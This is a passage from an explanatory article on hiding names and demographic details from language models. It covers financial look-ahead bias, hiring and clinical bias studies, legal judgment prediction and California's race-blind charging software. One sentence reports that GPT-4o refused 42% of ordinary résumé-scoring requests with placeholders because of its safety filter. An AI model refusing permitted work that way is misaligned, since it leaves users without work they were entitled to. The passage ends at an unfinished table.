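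Because the outcomes came after the training data ended, the model's memory of them can't explain why the original text predicted better. Wu and colleagues also tested transcripts from the year before the cutoff. If the model had remembered downgrades, its scores should have predicted better in that year. They predicted slightly worse, by 0.5 points for the original text and 0.9 for the spaCy version, and neither difference was significant. Many of the 12-month periods ran past the cutoff, so the researchers repeated the test with downgrades within three months and again found no sign of memory. The 12-month test's margin of error is wide enough that memory could still have added two or three points before the cutoff, so the comparison after the cutoff is stronger evidence.

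Numbers and names mattered most. Keeping either one recovered 1.1 of the 1.4 points lost, so they must partly substitute for each other. A debt figure can show that a company is in trouble, and so can the name of a company known to be in trouble. The study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of names. A user who wants to hide only the company could keep many of the numbers, although exact revenue figures may identify it.

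GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 67% of the spaCy versions and 9% of the rewritten ones, yet both versions lost about the same amount of information. The model apparently made little use of an identity it had to work out, though it predicted better when the names were visible.

Wu and colleagues had the model score each transcript on ten factors that S&P uses, such as liquidity and competitive position, and quote a passage to support each score. De-identification reduced the number of supported scores by only about 4%, but it often changed which passage the model quoted. For competitive position, only 34% of the original reasons kept the same quotation in the spaCy version. Even when the model quoted the same passage, it often judged the risk differently, and on most factors it became more pessimistic. The researchers attribute about 41% of the lost predictive power to changes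 in the evidence and 59% to different readings of the same evidence.

The loss depends on the task. A headline often states whether the news is good, while credit risk depends more on the company's circumstances. For news headlines, a one-standard-deviation rise in the sentiment score was associated with a return 0.439 percentage points higher when the score came from the original text and 0.432 points higher when it came from text with placeholders. In a seminar abstract published by the Universidad de Chile, the researchers who developed the mask-and-rewrite method report a similar result from a study of over 500,000 financial news articles. Among articles whose company a model could no longer identify, sentiment from the original and the rewritten text agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well.

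### The anonymization gap

Wu and colleagues also propose a way to find the documents that lose the most, without waiting to see which companies S&P downgrades. The model scores each document with and without the identifying details. Let $R$ be the original score and $A$ the de-identified score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. The anonymization gap is

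$$\text{Gap} = \left| \frac{A}{\rho} - R \right|$$

De-identified scores only partly follow the original ones, and dividing by $\rho$ corrects for this. In the downgrade data, $\rho$ was about 0.90, so a document with an original score of 1 would have a de-identified score of 0.9 on average. A document with those two scores has no gap.

Suppose two transcripts both have a de-identified score of 0.9, which becomes 1.0 after the division. The original version of the first scored 1.1, so its gap is 0.1. The original version of the second scored 0, so its gap is 1. If $\beta$ is the predictive strength of the original score, the model of Wu and colleagues gives the strength of the de-identified score at a gap of $g$ as

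$$b(g) = \frac{\beta}{\rho\,(1+g^2)}$$

With $\beta = 6.1$ points, this is about 6.7 for the first transcript's gap and 3.4 for the second's. A larger gap means the de-identified score contains more variation unrelated to the outcome. The data match the direction of this prediction. When the gap was one standard deviation larger, the de-identified score predicted downgrades about 37% less strongly with spaCy and 24% less strongly with the rewritten text.

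But the formula assumes that the de-identified score adds no useful information to the original one. As far as the test could show, that held for downgrades. If a name distracts the model, a large gap may instead mean that the original score is the bad one. If the model remembers the outcome, the gap may arise because de-identification keeps it from using that memory. Actual outcomes are therefore needed to tell which score is better.

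### Swapping details between documents

A program can swap details between documents instead of removing them. In *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, Greve and Sablica (2025) give the example of an earnings call by the chip maker AMD. Even with the names of the company and its executives removed, many models can identify AMD from the mention of a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York. If the program replaces the date and place with "late March" and "Texas" from another company's call, the combination no longer points to AMD.

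The program first divides the calls into passages and replaces direct identifiers with placeholders. It then groups passages with similar meanings and swaps details of the same kind between passages from different companies. These surrogates come from real documents, so each name remains as common in the whole collection as before. In a test on 35 calls from 2018, Greve and Sablica swapped organizations and products in about 4% of the passages. On those passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at naming the company fell from 93.4% to 60.2%, and GPT-4o's fell from 88.8% to 56.4%.

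Swapping can also bring in knowledge about the wrong company. After one swap, both models attributed a passage from Cadence, which makes chip-design software, to its rival Synopsys, and vice versa. A model asked to predict Cadence's results from the swapped Cadence passage might use what it knows about Synopsys. Greve and Sablica didn't test whether predictions from swapped text remain accurate. Placeholders are safer for a forecast because they at least don't suggest a false identity.

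### Separating lost evidence from removed bias

Let $\Delta$ be a model's performance with names minus its performance without them. It combines look-ahead bias $L$, useful context $C$ and distraction $D$:

$$\Delta_{\text{before cutoff}} = L + C - D \qquad \Delta_{\text{after cutoff}} = C - D$$

Outcomes from after the training cutoff are not in the model's training data. If names still improve predictions for that period, hiding them discards evidence. If predictions are better without names, the names are a distraction. If names help only before the cutoff, hiding them makes a backtest more valid. The difference in the effect of names between the two periods estimates $L$, provided $C$ and $D$ stay the same.

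For downgrades, the original text outperformed the spaCy version by 1.8 points before the cutoff and 1.4 points after it, so $L$ is only about 0.4 points. Most of the original text's advantage came from useful context.

The same calculation for Glasserman and Lin's returns gives about +3 basis points for the Thomson Reuters headlines and −11 for the others. A negative value could be due to chance, or it could mean that $C$ or $D$ changed. Memories of later events, which may have distracted the model in the Allergan case, can do so only before the cutoff. Wu and colleagues had a similar problem when they predicted share returns from earnings calls. All their scores predicted significantly worse before the cutoff, which neither memory nor its absence would explain, so they treated the test as uninformative for returns.

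For a live forecast, it is enough to compare the model's results with and without names on events after its training cutoff, and the user should keep the names if they help. A real model might do worse with the names, although an ideal reasoner never would. For a backtest within the training period, hiding names is reasonable if the model can recall outcomes, but a lower score without names doesn't prove that the bias is gone.

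Hiding names can make a backtest less informative. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, ranked eleven small models by how well they traded a US stock market fund in 2010–2020 and again in 2025, after all the models' training cutoffs. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.779 with names and 0.547 without. The researchers distinguish memory of a particular outcome from a lasting opinion, such as that NVIDIA is a strong company, by asking a model about the same company on different dates. If its confidence varies with the date, that suggests memory rather than opinion. When they reduced the influence of memory and left the names in place, the correlation rose to 0.846. These differences could be partly chance, because the study used one fund and one run per model.

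Testing after the cutoff is difficult mainly because a new model has only a short period to test on. *DatedGPT* (2026) avoids this by training twelve models whose data end in successive years from 2013 to 2024. A researcher can test the 2015 model on news from 2016 with every name in place, since its training data include nothing about what happened next. But each model has only 1.3 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that analysts use.

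## Hiding race, sex and origin from a model that judges people

A language model learned nothing in training about most job applicants and patients, so it has no facts to recall when it sees their names, unlike with a famous company's name. But a name still suggests a person's sex and origin, and the model may judge the person differently as a result.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked five models to score candidates from 1 to 10 using 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. They gave each résumé 12 male and 12 female first names in turn, always with the surname Sato. Résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average. When the researchers told the models to disregard the name and not to infer the candidate's sex from it, the gap was 0.137 points, which was not a statistically significant reduction.

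Next they used OpenAI's Privacy Filter to replace every name with a typed placeholder, and the gap almost disappeared. This was expected, because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions, so removing it made the two prompts identical. Identical prompts still received different scores in 17% of pairs, although the models ran at temperature 0. The experiment shows that a name can carry a bias that an instruction doesn't remove, but it didn't test résumés in which other details also suggest the candidate's sex.

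GPT-4o, the model with the strongest preference for female names, refused 42% of the requests that contained placeholders. The researchers attribute the refusals to its safety filter and left the model out of the redaction results. Surrogates might avoid the refusals, but they would again suggest a sex and an origin.

Names can also affect individuals without favoring any group. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 1,073 résumés under names typical of eight groups. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, but the sentence that judged the candidate's fit varied more, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. This variation made later hiring decisions in a simulation less stable. No group consistently gained or lost, so an audit that compares group averages would probably miss the problem. Hiding the name before the model writes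 the summary would remove this source of variation too.

### What still gives the applicant away

Take an invented résumé from Singapore after a detector has removed the name:

> [PERSON]. Accountant, six years' experience. Languages: English, Malay. Activities: kompang ensemble. Volunteering: serving meals at a mosque. Hobbies: baking pastries.

The kompang is a Malay hand drum. A reader will guess that the applicant is Malay and probably a woman, which is about what the name would have revealed. None of these details identifies the applicant, so a detector that looks for identifiers leaves them in place. Each is a proxy for ethnicity or sex, and several weak proxies together can support a confident guess.

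Leaving a sensitive attribute out of a decision is known as "fairness through unawareness." According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), this is generally not enough, because other information, such as a person's neighborhood, can act as a proxy for the attribute.

A résumé's descriptive wording can also affect how a model judges the applicant. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate a suitable salary for each applicant. For 300 résumés, they varied the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptive wording. Phrases such as "technical lead" were male-coded, and phrases such as "people manager" were female-coded. The table shows the percentage by which each change raised the estimate when the model played an ordinary recruiter.

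| Model | Male instead of female name, title and pronouns | Male-coded instead of female-coded wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 |

Removing the name, title and pronouns would therefore leave between two-fifths and two-thirds of the gap in the three models where those cues had a clear effect. The remainder isn't necessarily sex bias, because a model may estimate higher pay for technical leads than for people managers regardless of sex. If women more often describe themselves as people managers, they will still receive lower estimates after the names are gone.

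### Four thousand résumés without names

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details matter in Singapore. They wrote one neutral résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements and added a section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The section came in five versions for each of eight groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women. The resulting 4,000 résumés had no names and kept the qualifications of the originals.

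The 18 models in the study could easily tell the groups apart. Their F1 scores (from 0 to 1, averaged over the groups) ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for sex. Thirty-two human volunteers, nearly all of them Chinese, could also tell the groups apart, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for sex.

To find out which details gave the applicants away, Tan and colleagues removed them step by step. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

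| Details left in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |

Languages are enough to reveal ethnicity, while the model guesses sex from the other details combined. But the researchers always removed the languages last, so the fall to 0.13 shows only that a model can't guess ethnicity once every clue is gone. Deleting the languages alone might not help, since the drum ensemble and the mosque would still be there.

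The researchers then tested whether these details change who gets shortlisted. Each model scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and a group succeeded on a job if one of its résumés got the highest score. On average, groups succeeded on only about 30% of jobs, even though all the applicants for a job were equally qualified and should have tied for the top score. The gap between the most and least successful groups averaged 6.3 percentage points. Chinese men had the best average rank and Malay women the worst. In all four ethnic groups, men ranked above women.

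Some of the gap may be due to chance. Each rate is based on only 100 jobs, so even a model that treated all groups alike would usually produce some gap between the best and worst of eight rates. The models also largely ranked the groups in the same order, which is better evidence because chance would be very unlikely to produce it. But every model was given the same five versions for each group, so the rankings may also have matched because some versions happened to be more appealing.

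The added details can also be relevant to a job. A robotics club suggests technical interest, and Mandarin is useful in a country where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese, even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it. Tan and colleagues also compared résumés that differed only in the language line. The Chinese version did best with all four models, but the gap between the best and worst languages ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small to 13.3 points for GPT-5 mini. Clubs and hobbies can't explain these gaps because they were the same in every version, but the usefulness of Mandarin still could.

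Asking a model to explain its decision didn't reduce the average gap in shortlisting. The gap rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points, which could be chance.

### Deleting the language line

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) ran the test that the Singapore study lacked. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. Every version listed English as the only language. The versions differed in a few sentences about community work, activities and interests. These sentences suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, explicitly in some versions and subtly in others. One version of each résumé had no such hints.

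Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the hints were explicit, but their accuracy with the subtlest hints ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. So deleting the language line doesn't hide the applicant's background when the rest of the résumé is explicit. How much it helps with a typical résumé depends on how obvious the other hints are, and the study doesn't show how common each level of hint is among real applicants.

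Chen and Xiao also tested whether the models treated the groups differently, and the result depended on how they ran the test. When they showed a model two equally qualified candidates and required it to pick one, candidates from minority backgrounds were selected at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. In head-to-head contests between the two groups, that would correspond to minority candidates winning about 28 times out of 100. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so a ratio of 0.39 looks like severe bias.

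When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared. If the prompt forbids ties, a model has to choose even when it finds no meaningful difference, so its choice depends on its default tendencies. These models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. They also favored résumés with an extra section about activities, most strongly when that section suggested no particular background.

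Forbidding ties can create such a ratio. Suppose a model rates the candidates in 96 of 100 pairs as equal and favors the Anglo candidate in three of the other four. If ties are allowed, the score is three to one with 96 ties, and almost nobody is affected. If ties are forbidden and the model breaks them with a slight preference for more familiar wording, it might choose the Anglo candidate in 72 of the 100 pairs. The ratio is then 28 to 72, or 0.39, although the model's ratings of the candidates haven't changed.

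Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious, and it is spurious as a measure of how the models rate the candidates. But an employer who asks a model to choose between two people for the last interview also rules out a tie. Some people would then lose interviews because of the tilt, whatever caused it.

Ordinary scores showed almost no effect. Any difference between minority and Anglo candidates that was common to the models was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. The shortlisting test could hardly have detected a bias, because most models shortlisted everyone. That isn't surprising, since every résumé met all the mandatory requirements and most of the desirable ones.

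The artefact in the Sydney study doesn't directly undermine the Singapore result, because Tan and colleagues' prompt allowed ties, even though they describe their head-to-head comparison as a forced choice. But their study has a related problem, because they compared each variant with a neutral résumé that lacked the whole additional section. The variants won about 60% of the time on average. All four ethnic groups beat the neutral résumé, so most of this advantage probably comes from having the section at all. Tan and colleagues count the advantage as a departure from fairness, but the differences between groups, which were about 6.5 points, are better evidence of bias because all the groups had the section.

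The shortlisting measure magnifies small differences in another way, since a résumé that scores 84 counts as a complete failure if the top score is 85. When Chen and Xiao calculated the same measure for their own résumés, the margins of error were very wide and the order of the groups changed from model to model. The Singapore gaps don't show that the models rate Malay or Indian applicants much lower, though small differences in score can matter when hundreds of people apply and the employer interviews only the top few.

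In both studies, models can recognize an applicant's background without a name. The evidence that this changes hiring decisions is weaker and comes mainly from Singapore, where the researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details. An employer could remove all the proxies in these two experiments by deleting the whole additional section, but would have to do so for every résumé, since applicants without one seem to be at a disadvantage. In real résumés, schools, employers and job descriptions can also reveal a person's background, and those are harder to delete because they are part of the qualifications.

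### When the attribute is medical evidence

An accountant's sex doesn't affect the quality of the accounts, but a patient's sex can change the diagnosis. Take an invented note:

> 29-year-old woman with sudden pain low in the abdomen, dizzy on standing.

A doctor would order a pregnancy test immediately, because a pregnancy outside the womb can cause fatal bleeding. Changing "woman" to "man" normally rules that out and makes a twisted testicle one of the urgent possibilities. If the note says only "patient", a good answer has to cover both conditions or ask for the patient's sex. Ancestry can matter too. Sickle cell disease is much more common in people whose families come from places with a history of malaria. But a label such as "Black" is a crude substitute for ancestry, and a blood test shows whether the patient has the disease.

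A model may also guess a patient's sex when the text omits it. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) removed the patient's sex from 50 case descriptions in which it shouldn't affect the diagnosis. When four models had to answer "male" or "female", they labeled every psychiatry and rheumatology patient female and every cardiology patient male. As in the hiring study, much of this depended on forcing the models to choose. When they could abstain, GPT-4o mini always did, and the others abstained in 58% to 84% of cases.

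A model that declines to name a person's sex may still be assuming one. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with "patient" in hospital notes about women with anxiety. They then changed the internal state of a small open model, OLMo-7B, so that it processed each note as if the patient were male or female. This influenced whether the model considered the patient at risk of depression, even though the text of the note was the same. So a model's assumption about a patient's sex could affect its answer.

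The same study shows how a model can exaggerate a real difference. About 76% of Americans with multiple sclerosis are women. When Ahsan and colleagues asked OLMo to describe typical patients, 94% of the patients it described were women. The table shows what these percentages imply for a patient's risk, relative to an average of 1, assuming equal numbers of men and women in the population.

| Basis for the estimate | Woman | Man |
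|---|---|---|
| True association | 1.52 | 0.48 |
| Sex hidden | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sex shown, with OLMo's exaggerated association | 1.88 | 0.12 |

If the sex is hidden, the model overestimates a man's risk by a factor of two. If the sex is shown and the model exaggerates its association with the disease, it underestimates his risk by a factor of four and could miss the disease. A model that used the true association would be more accurate than in either case. OLMo's errors could be smaller in practice, because describing typical patients is a different task from diagnosing one. But the example shows why neither hiding nor showing a patient's sex is always safer.

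### Changing the patient and keeping the case

Most medical studies swap the attribute instead of removing it, to see whether the answer changes. In *CLIMB*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) took 199 hospital records of white men and changed the sex, ethnicity or type of insurance. They measured recall, the share of the patient's actual diagnoses that a model named. Recall fell in 11 of 13 models when the record described a woman, in some by four or five points. Changes in ethnicity and insurance had mixed effects.

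Part of any drop in performance is justified, because some of these men had diagnoses that only men can have. But 11 of the 13 models did worse even among patients without such a diagnosis, though the differences were not statistically significant. The models are also old now, and the swap left the man's other details, such as body measurements, in the record. CLIMB is therefore more useful for its method, which separates diagnoses that depend on sex from those that don't, than as evidence about current models.

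Tsintsiper and colleagues also swapped the sex in their 50 cases and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. The lists for men and women differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. They don't report how much two lists for the same sex would differ, but the men's and women's lists overlapped less when they raised the temperature, so some of the difference must be random.

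In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) accounted for how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is rerun. They cite a test in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of cases on a rerun, so a smaller change after a demographic swap is not evidence of bias. Young and Matthews presented pain cases with patients of four races and both sexes to 24 configurations of 17 models. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others suggested them only through a name.

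None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger of the two studies showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Pain ratings were equal to within one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioid decisions were less precise, and the smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The researchers note that two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, did show bias on similar cases. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of one configuration's answers and 93% of another's.

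Other medical tasks give less reassuring results. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 demographic versions. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference patients. In psychiatric tasks, *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) reports that models chose the right diagnosis 5% more often for patients described as African American than for patients described as white. A test that checks only the final answer can miss bias in the explanation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that a model may give the same diagnosis but add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or pain tolerance.

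### Hide it, or show it and correct

The case for hiding an attribute is strongest when it has no legitimate bearing on the decision, as in most hiring or when prosecutors decide on charges. Removing a name takes little effort, works with any model and doesn't require anyone to know which group the model favors. This is useful because the favored group differs between models. Those in the Japanese study favored women, while those in the salary study by Keita and colleagues favored men. An employer can also keep the names in a separate file and use them later to check whether the results differ between groups.

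The usual alternative for someone who can't retrain the model is to leave the attribute in and tell the model to be fair. The evidence that this works is poor. The instruction made no significant difference in the Japanese study. Keita and colleagues tested each model in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with fairness training. In the expert role, the salary gap in favor of men was a little smaller for three models and larger for the other two. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, is more optimistic and reports that changes to prompts and debiasing algorithms have shown promise, but it also calls for validated methods before hospitals use the models.

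Correction works better during training, and it can then be preferable to hiding. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a program removes every trace of a person's group, including the proxies. The model then has to give both groups the same distribution of predictions. If $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the true rates of a disease in the two groups, the error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$ satisfy

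$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

Suppose 30% of the women and 10% of the men in a clinic have a disease. A model that flags 30% of each group can be right about every woman, but it must wrongly flag at least 20% of the men. If it flags 10% of each group, it must miss the disease in at least 20% of the women. Whenever it flags the same share of both groups, its error rates for women and men add up to at least 20 percentage points.

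Parikh and colleagues compared complete removal with a milder method that makes the groups look alike only among people with the same outcome. Sick women then resemble sick men, but the model can still predict that more women than men are sick. They used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The table shows two of the tabular datasets, Adult (incomes) and Dutch. Accuracy here is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

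| Data | Method | Accuracy | Gap in error rates between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Nothing removed | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Adult | All traces of the group removed | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Adult | Removed among people with the same outcome | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| Dutch | Nothing removed | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Dutch | All traces of the group removed | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Dutch | Removed among people with the same outcome | 0.89 | 0.03 |

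Complete removal made the models less accurate and their errors less equal between groups. The milder method lost little accuracy and reduced the gap in errors, though on a third dataset, about crime in US communities, the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.28. The milder method can also hide real differences in disease severity between groups, and it may achieve equality by making predictions worse for the group that had the better ones.

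The experiments didn't involve language models reading text, but the argument applies to any predictor. It also shows that removing proxies has limits. A résumé is still useful without the applicant's hobby, but a medical note would be useless to a doctor if every symptom more common in women were deleted. The milder method works only if the developer knows each person's group and outcome during training, so someone has to record the attribute to correct for it.

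A hospital that sends notes to another company's model usually can't retrain it, but the hospital can edit the notes. It can replace the patient's name with a placeholder and keep "woman" and the age, because the name has no medical meaning. It can often replace an ancestry label with the relevant fact, such as a positive test for the sickle cell gene. It can also run a difficult case with and without the attribute, several times each to allow for noise. If the answers differ, the model may have used real evidence or a stereotype, and a doctor has to decide which.

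## Legal documents and race-blind charging

Court documents name parties, judges, places and dates. Some of these details help predict a case's outcome even when they have no legal weight. Researchers have measured this by hiding the details from prediction models. In California, many prosecutors now make their first decision about a case using a police report that a language model has redacted.

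### Human rights cases without names

In *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) trained models on 7,100 cases up to 2013 to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation, then tested them on 2,998 cases from 2014 to 2018. They repeated the experiment with typed placeholders in both the training and test texts, using spaCy to find the details to replace. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, where tossing a coin scores 49.1.

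| Model | Original text | Typed placeholders | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (counts words and phrases) | 71.8 | 70.9 | −0.9 |
| BiGRU-Att (reads the case as one long text) | 79.5 | 78.9 | −0.6 |
| HAN (reads each fact, then combines them) | 80.5 | 80.2 | −0.3 |
| HIER-BERT (the same, but built on BERT) | 82.0 | 80.1 | −1.9 |

A fifth model, plain BERT, could read only the beginning of each case and scored far below a coin toss on both versions.

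Chalkidis and colleagues interpret HIER-BERT's larger drop in score as a sign that the model was biased. The drop is probably real, since HIER-BERT's score varied by only about one point between training runs. But the placeholders hid much more than nationality, including dates, which can be legal evidence. The right to a fair trial includes a hearing within a reasonable time, so a case may depend on whether the proceedings lasted two years or nine. The words "he" and "she" stayed in the text, so the test couldn't show whether a model relied on the applicant's sex.

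The small losses don't show that the other models are unbiased either. Scores for BiGRU-Att and HAN varied by up to 2.7 points between runs, enough to hide a loss as large as HIER-BERT's. The researchers also retrained every model on the altered text, so a model could learn to use a proxy for the missing country, such as a type of court that few countries have. A better test of bias would change only the applicant's nationality and keep the facts the same.

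Saha and colleagues also found only small changes on this court's cases, without retraining. But the text may make prediction too easy. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, notes that France's highest civil and criminal court uses different words to introduce an argument when it rejects an appeal than when it overturns a ruling. A model can learn to predict the outcome from those words and ignore the names and facts. The text of the human rights cases also comes from the court's own descriptions, so its wording may give away some outcomes.

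### Judges under pseudonyms

Zambrano studied the judge's identity, which both human rights experiments would have treated as just another name. The data were 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law gives judges a lot of discretion in these cases, but also makes it a crime to use judges' names to analyze or predict their decisions. Zambrano therefore replaced each judge's name with a seven-letter word, such as "Anatole" or "Babiche", and kept the real names apart from the outcomes.

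Each judge always had the same pseudonym, so Zambrano could still group the rulings by judge. Llama 3.3 extracted facts such as the parents' requests, the child's preference and any history of abuse. Simpler models then predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. Thirteen specialist models each learned from one judge's rulings, and a general model learned from 11,975 rulings by other judges.

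With the random forest method, all 13 specialists beat the general model on their own judge's cases, by an average of about five F1 points. Nine of the 13 did so with each of two other methods. Redacting the judges' names would have made this comparison impossible.

The result suggests that the judge matters, but the evidence is weaker than 13 out of 13 implies. The specialists' test sets contained only about 60 to 165 rulings. Many cases also involved siblings, who usually share the same facts and outcome. If one sibling's ruling was in the training data and another's was in the test set, the specialist had an advantage that the general model lacked. Most of the judges also sat in a single city, so a specialist may have learned local practice. And the patterns a specialist learns aren't always particular to its judge. The model trained on the rulings of "Faubers", a judge in Besançon, scored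 92.1 on those of "Kochias" in Saint-Denis, while Kochias's own model scored 84.7.

### Contracts and case files

It is hard to find good evidence on how redaction changes a current language model's answers about contracts or case files. Saha and colleagues used older classifiers, and Zhou and colleagues' legal questions were multiple-choice. The legal research covered in *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) is mostly about finding sensitive passages in court documents and whether a model can identify the people in them.

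An invented contract shows why results from court predictions may not carry over:

> Northgate Ltd may end this agreement if Brill GmbH has not delivered by 1 June. English law applies.

With typed placeholders, a model can't tell which company may end the agreement, whether the deadline has passed, or which country's law to apply. Indexed placeholders solve only the first problem. A law firm could usually replace the companies' names and keep the date and the governing law, which rarely identify anyone by themselves.

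### How race-blind charging works

Prosecutors decide whether to charge a suspect largely from the police report. In race-blind charging, someone first removes details that reveal race, and a prosecutor makes an initial decision from the redacted version. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot in the district attorney's office of a large US county. Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors’ Decisions Race-Blind?*, an interview with Chohlas-Wood, names San Francisco and Yolo County as the pilot sites.

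California made the practice compulsory from January 2025. Section 741 of its Penal Code, as set out in the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), requires these steps:

1. Staff who have no part in the charging decision, or a computer program, redact the report.
2. A prosecutor who doesn't know the redacted facts decides whether to charge the case at all, but not which charges to bring.
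3. The case goes to a second, complete review with the unredacted report and all the evidence.
4. If the two decisions differ, the office records the change and the reason for it.

If an office can't put a case through the blind review, it must record why. Offices may exclude ten kinds of cases, including homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence and fights captured on video. A former legislator who wrote the law told the commission that charging decisions in the excluded cases require evidence outside the police report, such as recordings or DNA.

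The commission decides when California must reimburse local governments for work the state imposes on them. On August 14, 2026, it voted 6–0 that counties and cities can recover the costs of race-blind charging from July 2023 onward. The state must pay for developing the process, redacting the narrative part of the report, making the first decision and recording changes. It doesn't have to pay for the second review, which prosecutors already did before the law, or for redacting the rest of the report, which is optional.

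Costs vary widely between counties. Santa Clara County gets its redaction software free, but put its labor and vendor costs at $2.0 million in the first financial year and $4.3 million in the next. Sutter County, which is much smaller and pays for a commercial service, estimated its costs at $39,160 and $21,120.

### What the software removes and misses

Santa Clara uses software called bc2, which 29 of California's 58 counties reported using in 2025. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), by bc2's developers Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, tests how well the software works.

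The program converts the report to text, and GPT-4.1 picks out the narrative and redacts it. State guidelines require removing names, explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, and skin color. The program also removes hair and eye color, hairstyles, addresses, neighborhoods, businesses and landmarks. It uses indexed placeholders such as [Victim 3] and keeps them consistent across all documents in a case. If GPT-4.1 changes too much of the other text, the program rejects the output and tries again.

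Walia and colleagues collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states through public records requests. They tested bc2's redaction on 1,067 of them, each with a narrative of at least 250 words and no earlier redactions, and used GPT-5.5 to check for anything bc2 had missed. In 3.3% of the reports, at least one detail that bc2 was required to redact remained. Counting locations as well raised the failure rate to 6.7%, compared with 30.0% for the first version of bc2, which often missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man.

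These rates may be too low. The developers corrected the program using errors in the same reports they used to measure the improvement. They also adjusted GPT-5.5's counts with human labels, but their human reviewer read only 25 reports of 250 words or more. At a failure rate of 3.3%, 25 reports would contain about one failure.

Even so, the program did far better than general-purpose detectors. It left at least one name in 2.1% of the reports, while OpenAI's Privacy Filter left one in 66.6%. The filter has 98% recall on OpenAI's synthetic benchmark, but a long report gives a detector many chances to miss a name. If a detector has an independent 98% chance of finding each mention, it will miss at least one in 64% of reports that mention names 50 times.

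In 2025, prosecutors in 17 offices used the program bc2 to complete blind reviews of 119,030 cases. Walia and colleagues report that the offices found incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the reports bc2 processed. But that figure seems to include 93,091 referrals from Los Angeles, which gave no breakdown of its failures. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6%. The offices probably also counted failures differently, since Contra Costa reported 678 incomplete redactions and San Luis Obispo only two.

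The other 16 offices recorded 7,972 cases that they could not review blind. In 3,680 of them, the prosecutor already knew the case or had seen identifying information. Redaction also made some reports harder to use. Prosecutors found the redacted narrative hard to read in 751 cases, and in 150 there were several suspects or it was unclear who was who.

### Guessing race from what remains

Removing every required detail doesn't necessarily hide race, because other details can act as proxies. To measure this, Walia and colleagues used 1,445 reports that each involved one arrested person and stated their race. About 55% of the arrested people were White, 36% Black and 9% from other groups.

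They first had the language model grok-4.3 read each original report and separately score many kinds of clue, including names, places, language, clothing, religion, work and vehicles. A score near 100 pointed to a non-White person and a score near 0 to a White person. They then trained four statistical models to predict race from different sets of these scores. To predict race for each report, they trained each model on all the other reports.

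The table shows each model's AUC for reports within the same county. AUC is the chance that a model scores a report about a non-White person higher than one about a White person. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Information the model had | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
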